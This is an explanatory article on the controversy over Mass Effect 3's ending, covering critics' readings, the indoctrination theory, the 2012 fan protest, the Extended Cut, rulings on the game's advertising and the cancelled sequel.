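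In Uncanny Magazine's *Trash Fantasias, or Why Mass Effect 3's Ending Was Bad Actually*, Katherine Cross argues that the ending is much worse than a hard choice. She adopts her partner's name for it, "choose-your-colour genocide", after the red, blue and green explosions. She writes that Destroy exterminates the geth, Control effectively enslaves the Reapers, and Synthesis forces a change on billions of people who would have personal, moral or spiritual objections. She calls letting one hero dispose of whole species the most toxic power fantasy of all, in reply to some critics who had praised the ending for denying players an easy victory.

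The word "genocide" is accurate for Destroy whenever the geth are alive. It is a stretch for Control, which kills no people, and for Synthesis, where the complaint is about consent. Cross also says that nothing in the game challenges the horror of the decision. That is too strong for the Extended Cut, in which Shepard can say that nobody should make such a decision and then refuse to make it. Her broader complaint still holds, because Shepard loses the war by refusing.

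Input's *'Mass Effect 3' works better as propaganda than an RPG* makes a similar charge in political terms. It treats organics and synthetics as races, and concludes that the only choices are genocide, slavery or forced assimilation because the game presents a mixed society as doomed. It also calls Synthesis morally identical to the harvest. Both disregard consent, but Synthesis, unlike the harvest, leaves people alive. The essay's stronger point is that players who made peace on Rannoch have already seen a mixed society begin to work, and the ending gives them no way to build on it.

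### The options as policies towards powerful AI

The three options can easily be read as policies towards powerful AI, though none of these critics does so. Destroy eliminates AI, Control puts a mind derived from a human in command of it, and Synthesis merges people with it.

Destroy is simple, and it works without anyone having to understand the machines. But it kills helpful AIs along with murderous ones, and its effect lasts only until somebody builds new ones. Control avoids both problems by putting a human mind in command, but everybody's safety then depends on that mind staying decent while it holds power that no human has ever held. Synthesis is meant to remove the conflict of interest between organics and machines by merging them, but the Catalyst's version can't be tried on volunteers first, and nobody can opt out.

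Shepard cannot correct the Catalyst's goal and leave everyone else unchanged. Shepard cannot tell it that preserving people requires their consent, or that the Reapers should guard against hostile machines and otherwise keep away. Destroy eliminates the Catalyst along with its goal. Control comes closest, since Shepard could give the Reapers those orders, but Shepard has to stop being human and replace the Catalyst rather than correct it. Synthesis keeps the goal and changes the galaxy to meet it.

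### Whether Shepard can believe the Catalyst

Shepard has to choose without seeing the epilogues, and the only description of the options comes from the AI that has been directing the enemy. Mass Effect Indoctrination's *Introduction* (2012), on a fan site about the ending, quotes a Forbes article that compares the options to an unfamiliar potion in a dungeon. Players drink it because potions in games usually help, but someone really in the dungeon would have no reason to. The article therefore describes refusal as reasonable for Shepard, who does not know this is a game.

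The site replies that Destroy might work even if the Catalyst is lying, whereas refusal gives up the chance of winning now. This is a good argument unless a trick could be worse than defeat, which is hard to imagine when the Reapers are about to harvest everyone.

The Catalyst's behaviour also counts in its favour. The Reapers were winning, the Crucible had not fired, and Shepard was unconscious until the Catalyst said "Wake up." If it had wanted only to continue the harvest, it could have said nothing rather than explain how to destroy the Reapers.

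The Catalyst's advice about which option to take deserves less trust. It calls Synthesis the ideal solution and discourages Destroy, partly by telling Shepard, "Even you are partly synthetic". It is hinting that Destroy will kill Shepard too, but Shepard survives if EMS is high enough.

### The indoctrination theory

Many players decided that the meeting with the Catalyst was not real. In the indoctrination theory, the Reapers have been influencing Shepard's mind throughout the trilogy, and the ending is a hallucination in which they try to take full control of it. Versions differ about when the hallucination starts, but in the best known, it begins when a Reaper's beam strikes Shepard in London, shortly before the meeting. In this theory, choosing Control or Synthesis means giving in to the Reapers, while choosing Destroy means resisting them and waking up.

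Supporters point to several pieces of evidence:

- The Catalyst looks like a boy whom Shepard failed to save on Earth and has seen in nightmares since. Mass Effect Indoctrination argues that it took his form from Shepard's mind to win sympathy.
- The Reapers had indoctrinated both the Illusive Man and Saren, the characters associated with Control and Synthesis. The transcriber of *Mass Effect 2 Arrival DLC Transcript* counts them among the rare victims who could still function fairly well.
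- Control is blue and Destroy is red, the colours the games use for Paragon and Renegade. This could be a trick to make resistance look like the wicked choice.
- Only Destroy can end with Shepard breathing in the rubble, which could be the moment of waking.
- In *Leviathan*, a Leviathan takes over Shepard's mind and speaks through people Shepard remembers. Shepard is on all fours when one of them approaches, much as in the meeting with the Catalyst.

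The boy's appearance does suggest that the Catalyst can read Shepard's memories, but it could still be describing the Crucible truthfully. The resemblance to the *Leviathan* scene is also what one might expect of a machine that the Leviathans built. That resemblance is not enough to prove that the meeting with the Catalyst is at least partly a hallucination, although the site treats the scene as proof.

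Refusal is the harder problem for the theory. A Shepard who rejects everything the Catalyst offers resists at least as firmly as one who picks Destroy, so that Shepard should wake up too. Instead the Reapers win, and another species finds Liara's message thousands of years later. The site's detailed case for the theory was written before the Extended Cut, although its author thinks little in it needs to change.

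BioWare did not rule the theory out at first. According to Gameranx, when a fan asked about it at PAX East in 2012, BioWare's Michael Gamble said only that the theory showed how committed the fans were. Nine years later, Hepler told TheGamer, "We didn't write that." He said the scene was a little trippy because Shepard was nearly dead, and that the writers had never held the meetings needed to plant such a twist throughout the game.

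That settles what the writers intended, but players can still prefer the theory. Hepler, who finds it interesting, encouraged fans to write stories and make modifications based on it. The novelist Max Gladstone, in *Crisis on Question Mountain*, calls such theories "strong misreadings". Input suggests that this one became popular because the ending forces Shepard to accept the Reapers' view of the world, which Shepard never has to do if the scene is a hallucination.

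## The protest, the Extended Cut and the cancelled sequel

BioWare's writers considered reasons for the harvest other than the conflict between organics and synthetics. Drew Karpyshyn, lead writer of the first game and co-lead writer of the second, left the series before the third. PC Gamer reported that he had considered basing the finale on dark energy, a force that only organics could use. Using it might damage space and time, so the Reapers would wipe out organics to stop them. Karpyshyn admitted that the plan was not "super fleshed out". Chris Hepler told TheGamer that the games contain hints of a dark energy crisis, which the Citadel's species and the Reapers might have fought together, but he never heard anyone suggest using those hints.

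Dark energy would have given the Reapers a better case, because scientists in the story could have measured the damage to space, whereas nobody can check the Catalyst's prediction about machines. But the war on Rannoch would then have been irrelevant to the finale.

TechRadar's *Mass Effect 3's original ending sounds much better than what we got* describes another of Karpyshyn's rough plans. Shepard's side would lure the Reapers into the mass relays and blow up the network, which would also cut civilisations off from one another. He thought it would be hard to work out what the next series of games could do after that. BioWare also discarded a version in which Shepard finds a captive Reaper queen inside the Citadel and chooses among three ways of dealing with her, much like the three options in the finished game.

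A script leak may also have changed the story. According to Windows Central, a version got out a few months before release, and BioWare allegedly altered major scenes to avoid spoilers. In the alleged script, the Catalyst was Javik, a survivor of an earlier cycle. The evidence for this comes from Reddit users, and BioWare's writers describe the decision differently.

### A quick decision and a late script

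According to Hepler, the lead writer, the lead gameplay designer and the executive producer embraced Destroy, Control and Synthesis "from the get-go". Hepler was planning three encyclopedia entries that would gradually reveal the Crucible as a scientifically plausible weapon, but the leads had approved their own version before he finished the second. To pitch his version, he would have had to ask them to wait a week while he consulted experts. He also worried that Nancy Kress, whose novel *Probability Moon* had given him the idea, might sue.

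According to Prima Games' *Mass Effect 3 ending*, which draws on journalist Geoff Keighley's behind-the-scenes app *The Final Hours of Mass Effect 3*, the writers argued over the last lines of dialogue until the end of 2011. BioWare moved Martin Sheen's recording session as the Illusive Man from August to mid-November to give them more time. That November, designers were still testing a sequence in which the player would lose control of Shepard to the Reapers, the closest BioWare is known to have come to the indoctrination theory. They dropped it because it was too hard to combine with dialogue choices.

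Lead writer Mac Walters said that in an earlier version, players could ask "a bunch of questions" at the end and get answers. He and executive producer Casey Hudson decided to keep the conversation general and leave out what players did not need to know, such as how long the Reapers had been harvesting. Walters had written "Lots of speculation for everyone" under his notes on possible endings.

Patrick Moran, a senior gameplay designer, told TheGamer that a good number of the team pushed back against the ending. He sent an email challenging it and got no reply. Senior writer Neil Pollner believes that most of the team did not know how the game would end. A forum post went further, claiming that Hudson and Walters wrote the finale without the other writers and ignored their protests. Harmon (2012) explains in *Mass Effect 3 Writer Allegedly Slams Controversial Ending* that readers attributed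 the post to the BioWare writer Trick Weekes, but its authorship is disputed, and Moran's account does not depend on it.

### What players saw in March 2012

In the original version, Shepard heard the Catalyst's argument and made a choice. A wave of red, blue or green energy then spread through the mass relays and destroyed them. The wave caught the Normandy in flight, and the ship crashed on a remote planet. The game did not show what happened to most of the characters, or to Rannoch.

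The most common joke about this ending was that the player's decisions mainly changed the colour of the explosions, and it was a fair description. Jay Turner, who wrote for the second and third games, was "pretty OK" with the ending the first time, but became upset when he replayed the game and realised the same thing.

Players also felt that their earlier decisions no longer mattered. Most of those decisions did affect the available options through EMS. But EMS does not record whether the geth are among Shepard's forces, so two players who had left the galaxy in very different states could see almost the same final minutes.

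Hudson defended the ending by arguing that the whole of *Mass Effect 3* was the ending. In a statement printed in Game Informer's *BioWare Responds To Mass Effect 3 Endings* (2012), he called the game "a series of endings to key plots and storylines". That description fits the war on Rannoch well, since its three outcomes each get their own scenes, but it fits the last choice less well because the March version never showed what happened to the geth the player had saved on Rannoch.

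Other players wanted to know what had happened to the characters they had spent three games with. Parts of the ending were also hard to reconcile with the rest of the story. Without relays, the fleets that had gathered to save Earth had no obvious way home. In *Arrival*, an add-on to the second game, a single exploding relay destroys its star system, so the new ending seemed to imply destruction on a scale that nobody mentioned. The game also didn't explain why the Normandy had left the battle.

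The last complaint was about what BioWare had promised. Two months before release, Kollar (2012) asked Hudson in *Casey Hudson On Finishing Mass Effect 3, DLC Plans* whether the endings would be as complex as those of the second game. Hudson said they would be much more complex, because this was the end of the story and the studio did not have to worry about "eventually tying them back together somewhere". He said players would not be able to say how many endings there were, or whether they "got ending A, B, or C", but when the game came out in March, they could.

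### From the petition to the announcement

The protest grew quickly. By 12 March, within a week of release, more than 28,000 people had voted in a poll on BioWare's forum and over 14,000 had supported a Facebook petition, according to Ten Ton Hammer's *Mass Effect 3 Fans Petition for New Ending* (2012). A week later the Facebook page had more than 42,000 likes.

That second count comes from AFP's *'Mass Effect 3' game fans campaign for new ending* (2012), which describes the campaign as a demand for a happier ending. Some players did want one, but the demands quoted in Game Informer's *Mass Effect 3 Petition Raises $40K* (2012) include a fuller explanation of the story and of the consequences of players' decisions, which a sad ending could have provided.

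The Retake Mass Effect petition also collected money for Child's Play, a charity that gives games and toys to children in hospital. The organisers hoped to show that they were not "angry or entitled", and raised $40,000 in a day. Jerry Holkins, whose webcomic Penny Arcade had founded the charity, halted the drive after the total passed $80,000. Engadget's *'Retake Mass Effect 3' donations remained largely with Child's Play* (2012) quotes him as saying that some donors thought they were paying for a new ending and asked how much it would cost to produce. PayPal had also contacted the charity about refund requests, but only a handful of people asked for their money back.

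Around 17 March, a player using the name El_Spike complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that the ending did not live up to the claims in BioWare's advertising and interviews (Hilliard, 2012, *Mass Effect 3 Ending Fighter Goes To The FTC*). GamesIndustry.biz's *Mass Effect 3 publisher struck by FTC complaints over game ending* reported that he also complained to the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles disputes between customers and companies, and planned to return the game if BioWare had not addressed the ending within 30 days.

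BioWare's position shifted over the same weeks. At first it said only that it was collecting feedback and had "ruled nothing out", as quoted in MCV's *'Retake Mass Effect' campaign raises $67,000 for charity*. Hudson then issued a statement defending a bittersweet ending as the only one true to the "agonizing decisions" Shepard had made, but he accepted that some devoted fans "needed more closure, more answers, and more time to say goodbye".

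On 21 March Muzyka published *To Mass Effect 3 players, from Dr. Ray Muzyka, co-founder of BioWare*, an open letter in which he called the criticism "incredibly painful" and promised news in April. He pointed to more than 75 perfect review scores and said that BioWare would not tolerate attacks on individual team members. The letter was conciliatory, but citing the review scores did not address the complaint, since many protesters also thought highly of the game up to its last scene.

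BioWare announced the Extended Cut on 5 April. Hudson says in EA's *BioWare Announces Mass Effect 3* (2012) that the studio had reordered its plans for add-ons to make it. In a Q&A on its blog, BioWare wrote, "Are we going to change the ending of the game? No," and ruled out any further ending add-ons.

### Two verdicts on the advertising

The announcement did not settle the question of false advertising. Both bodies that gave an opinion examined the same two slogans from the game's website, "the decisions you make completely shape your experience and outcome" and "radically different ending scenarios".

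Marjorie Stephens of the Better Business Bureau of Northern Indiana asked in a blog post whether BioWare had advertised falsely, and answered, "Technically, yes, they did" (quoted in GameSpot's *Mass Effect 3 falsely advertised, says BBB*). She considered the first slogan an absolute claim that the game did not meet. GamingBolt's *Better Business Bureau- Mass Effect 3 was falsely advertised* (2012) reported her verdict on 11 April.

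In June the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) reached the opposite conclusion after three people complained. EA told the ASA that the ending began three to five hours before the last scene, and that almost every decision affected EMS and, through it, the ending. The ASA found the three options "thematically quite different" and accepted that earlier choices caused many smaller variations. It reasoned that most consumers would realise a game could have only a finite number of outcomes, and it did not uphold the complaint.

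The two verdicts can be reconciled because they rest on different tests. Stephens read "completely" literally, a test no game could pass. The ASA asked what a typical customer would expect, which is a better test of whether an advertisement misleads. The ASA's reasoning is weaker on "radically different", because although the options have very different consequences, the player had to imagine most of them before the Extended Cut. Neither body considered what Hudson had told Game Informer, which was more specific than either slogan.

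### What the Extended Cut changed

The Extended Cut came out on 26 June, and on 4 July for PlayStation 3 owners outside North America. To see it, players had to go back to a saved game from before an attack on Cerberus's base and play to the end again. It answered the complaints unevenly:

| Complaint in March | What changed in June |
|---|---|
| The scenes were nearly identical | Each option has its own narrated epilogue |
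| Earlier decisions did not count | The epilogues show characters, species and worlds, and vary with the player's decisions and EMS |
| There was no closure | Players learn what happened to much of the crew |
| Events contradicted the story | The relays can be repaired, and a new scene shows the Normandy leaving the battle |
| The Catalyst explained too little | Shepard can ask it more questions |
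| Shepard had to accept its terms | Shepard can refuse, and the Reapers win |

BioWare wrote in its notice *Mass Effect 3: Extended Cut* that the add-on "does not fundamentally change the endings". This is true of Destroy, Control and Synthesis, but the add-on also introduced refusal, which has its own speech, defeat and epilogue and would ordinarily count as a new ending.

The longer conversation with the Catalyst looks like a partial return to the version that Walters and Hudson had cut, since players could once again ask questions and get answers. Restoring that version was probably not the only reason for the new dialogue, but the similarity suggests that the writers had planned an explanation and left it out for reasons of style.

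Shortly before the release, Hudson said in an interview mentioned in Kotaku's *Mass Effect 3 Executive Producer Casey Hudson* that "you can never completely satisfy everyone." Opinion was divided. Joe Juba of Game Informer called the additions a "substantial improvement", while Paul Tassi of Forbes thought them "too little, far too late". The player who had complained to the Federal Trade Commission was satisfied. In *The New Ending (more ME3)* (2012), on the University of Richmond blog Playing at Leadership, a blogger who had disliked the original ending was not thrilled by the extended one.

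Hepler, who considered much of the criticism legitimate, felt "a lot better" about the team's work afterwards. He described the Extended Cut as about as good as BioWare could make it, given the decisions the studio had already made. Its epilogues could show the results of the final choice but could not offer a different choice to players who objected to the original.

### The dispute over artistic integrity

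Several critics thought BioWare should have left the ending alone. They argued that a studio that rewrites its work under pressure gives up its own vision and encourages other audiences to demand the same. Ken Levine, who had directed *BioShock*, expected players to be disappointed by a revised ending. The game scholar Juul argued in *Why You should Never Ask for a New Ending* that people become invested in different parts of a popular work, so it is hard to know which of them a new ending should serve.

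Players who protested the ending could cite Hudson's own statement, which called the series "a collaboration between developers and players". Among its examples were Garrus and Tali, who became love interests in the second game because fans had asked for it. Players had heard for years that the story was theirs, so they had some reason to think that this included the ending. Stephen Totilo of Kotaku welcomed the studio's willingness to reconsider, and Erik Kain of Forbes thought the episode might be good for relations between players and developers.

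The argument from artistic integrity is strongest against the demand for a happy ending. A writer can decide that victory requires sacrifice, and customers' disappointment does not make that decision a mistake. The argument is much weaker against complaints about missing scenes, contradictions and broken promises. Explaining how the Normandy left the battle does not compromise anyone's vision. BioWare's vision was also less unified than the phrase "artistic integrity" implies, given Moran's account and the rewriting that continued until the end of 2011.

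Abuse made the ending harder to debate, and Katherine Cross recalls in Uncanny Magazine that harassment and threats dominated the reaction. In 2012 she dismissed the protest as another tantrum by entitled players and defended the ending as flawed but misunderstood art. She changed her mind after replaying the trilogy in 2020. She now argues that these games are a fantasy about being the hero who finds the ideal outcome, and that a finale that suddenly withholds one is incoherent rather than profound. The possibility of peace on Rannoch supports her reading, but the same war also punishes players who have not prepared for peace, so the series had already denied some players the outcome they wanted.

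### Fourteen years of endings

Players have since made their own versions of the finale. The *Happy Ending Mod*, by a fan called Audemus, removes the scene with the Catalyst and leaves Destroy as the only ending. The Reapers die, while EDI, the geth and Shepard can all live. This gives players the victory many had wanted but removes the dilemma. Another modification, *Priority: Earth Overhaul*, rebuilds the final mission and lets Shepard fight alongside the geth.

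BioWare did not revise the endings again. When the Legendary Edition came out in 2021, the developers hoped people who played all three games together would judge the ending more kindly.

A sequel was harder to write because the three endings leave the galaxy in incompatible states. *Mass Effect: Andromeda* (2017) avoided this problem by moving the story to another galaxy. BioWare announced a further game in 2020 but never gave it a release date.

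On 21 October 2026 BioWare confirmed that it was closing and that early development of the next Mass Effect was ending. EA had completed a $55 billion buyout in August, which left it with about $18 billion of debt, according to Gamereactor's *EA shuts down BioWare and cancels the next Mass Effect* (2026). EA was cutting about 400 jobs, some 50 of them at BioWare.

A trailer then leaked under the title *Mass Effect: Universe*, which has since been confirmed as the game's real title. Romain Toutain, the game's former technical director, explained the name in a French livestream. GamesRadar+'s *Mass Effect 5 is called Universe* reported his comments from a fan's translation. He said players could have combined their saved games to create parallel universes, or "different timelines, basically". He called this a simplification, but said the game took account of all the choices made in the earlier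 games.

Other leaks, summarised by the critic Kenneth Shepard (2026) in Kotaku, suggest that the cancelled sequel would have accommodated Destroy, Control and Synthesis, but how it would have done so is unknown. The leaks he mentions do not include the refusal ending, which would have left no human civilisation for a sequel to depict.

The fullest first-hand account comes from Catherynne Valente, a novelist who wrote for *Universe*. In November she answered questions on Reddit in support of Save Mass Effect, a campaign to revive the studio or the series. She said she had spent "a very long and laborious time" on the endings. The aim was to tell a coherent new story without making players feel that nothing had mattered or favouring one kind of player over another.

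Many fans had urged BioWare to make Destroy canon, meaning the official version of events, and move on. Valente replied that she felt as strongly about Synthesis as others did about Destroy. Making Destroy canon would also have broken Hudson's rule, stated before the third game's release, that "there is no canon". The team settled on several solutions that worked together, but confidentiality agreements prevent Valente from describing them. GamesRadar+'s *Mass Effect Universe would "clean up" Mass Effect 3's endings* also reports her caution that the game was far from finished and its details could still have changed.

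So BioWare had to reconcile the endings after all, a task Hudson had thought it would avoid with the third game. In *BioWare Writer Reflects On Mass Effect And Dragon Age's Series-Spanning Choices*, an interview published on 4 December, Kenneth Shepard (2026) quotes Weekes calling the practice of carrying choices from game to game "a deal with the devil". Fans are still lobbying for *Universe*, although one of its former developers doubts that EA will sell the series to anyone who might finish it.
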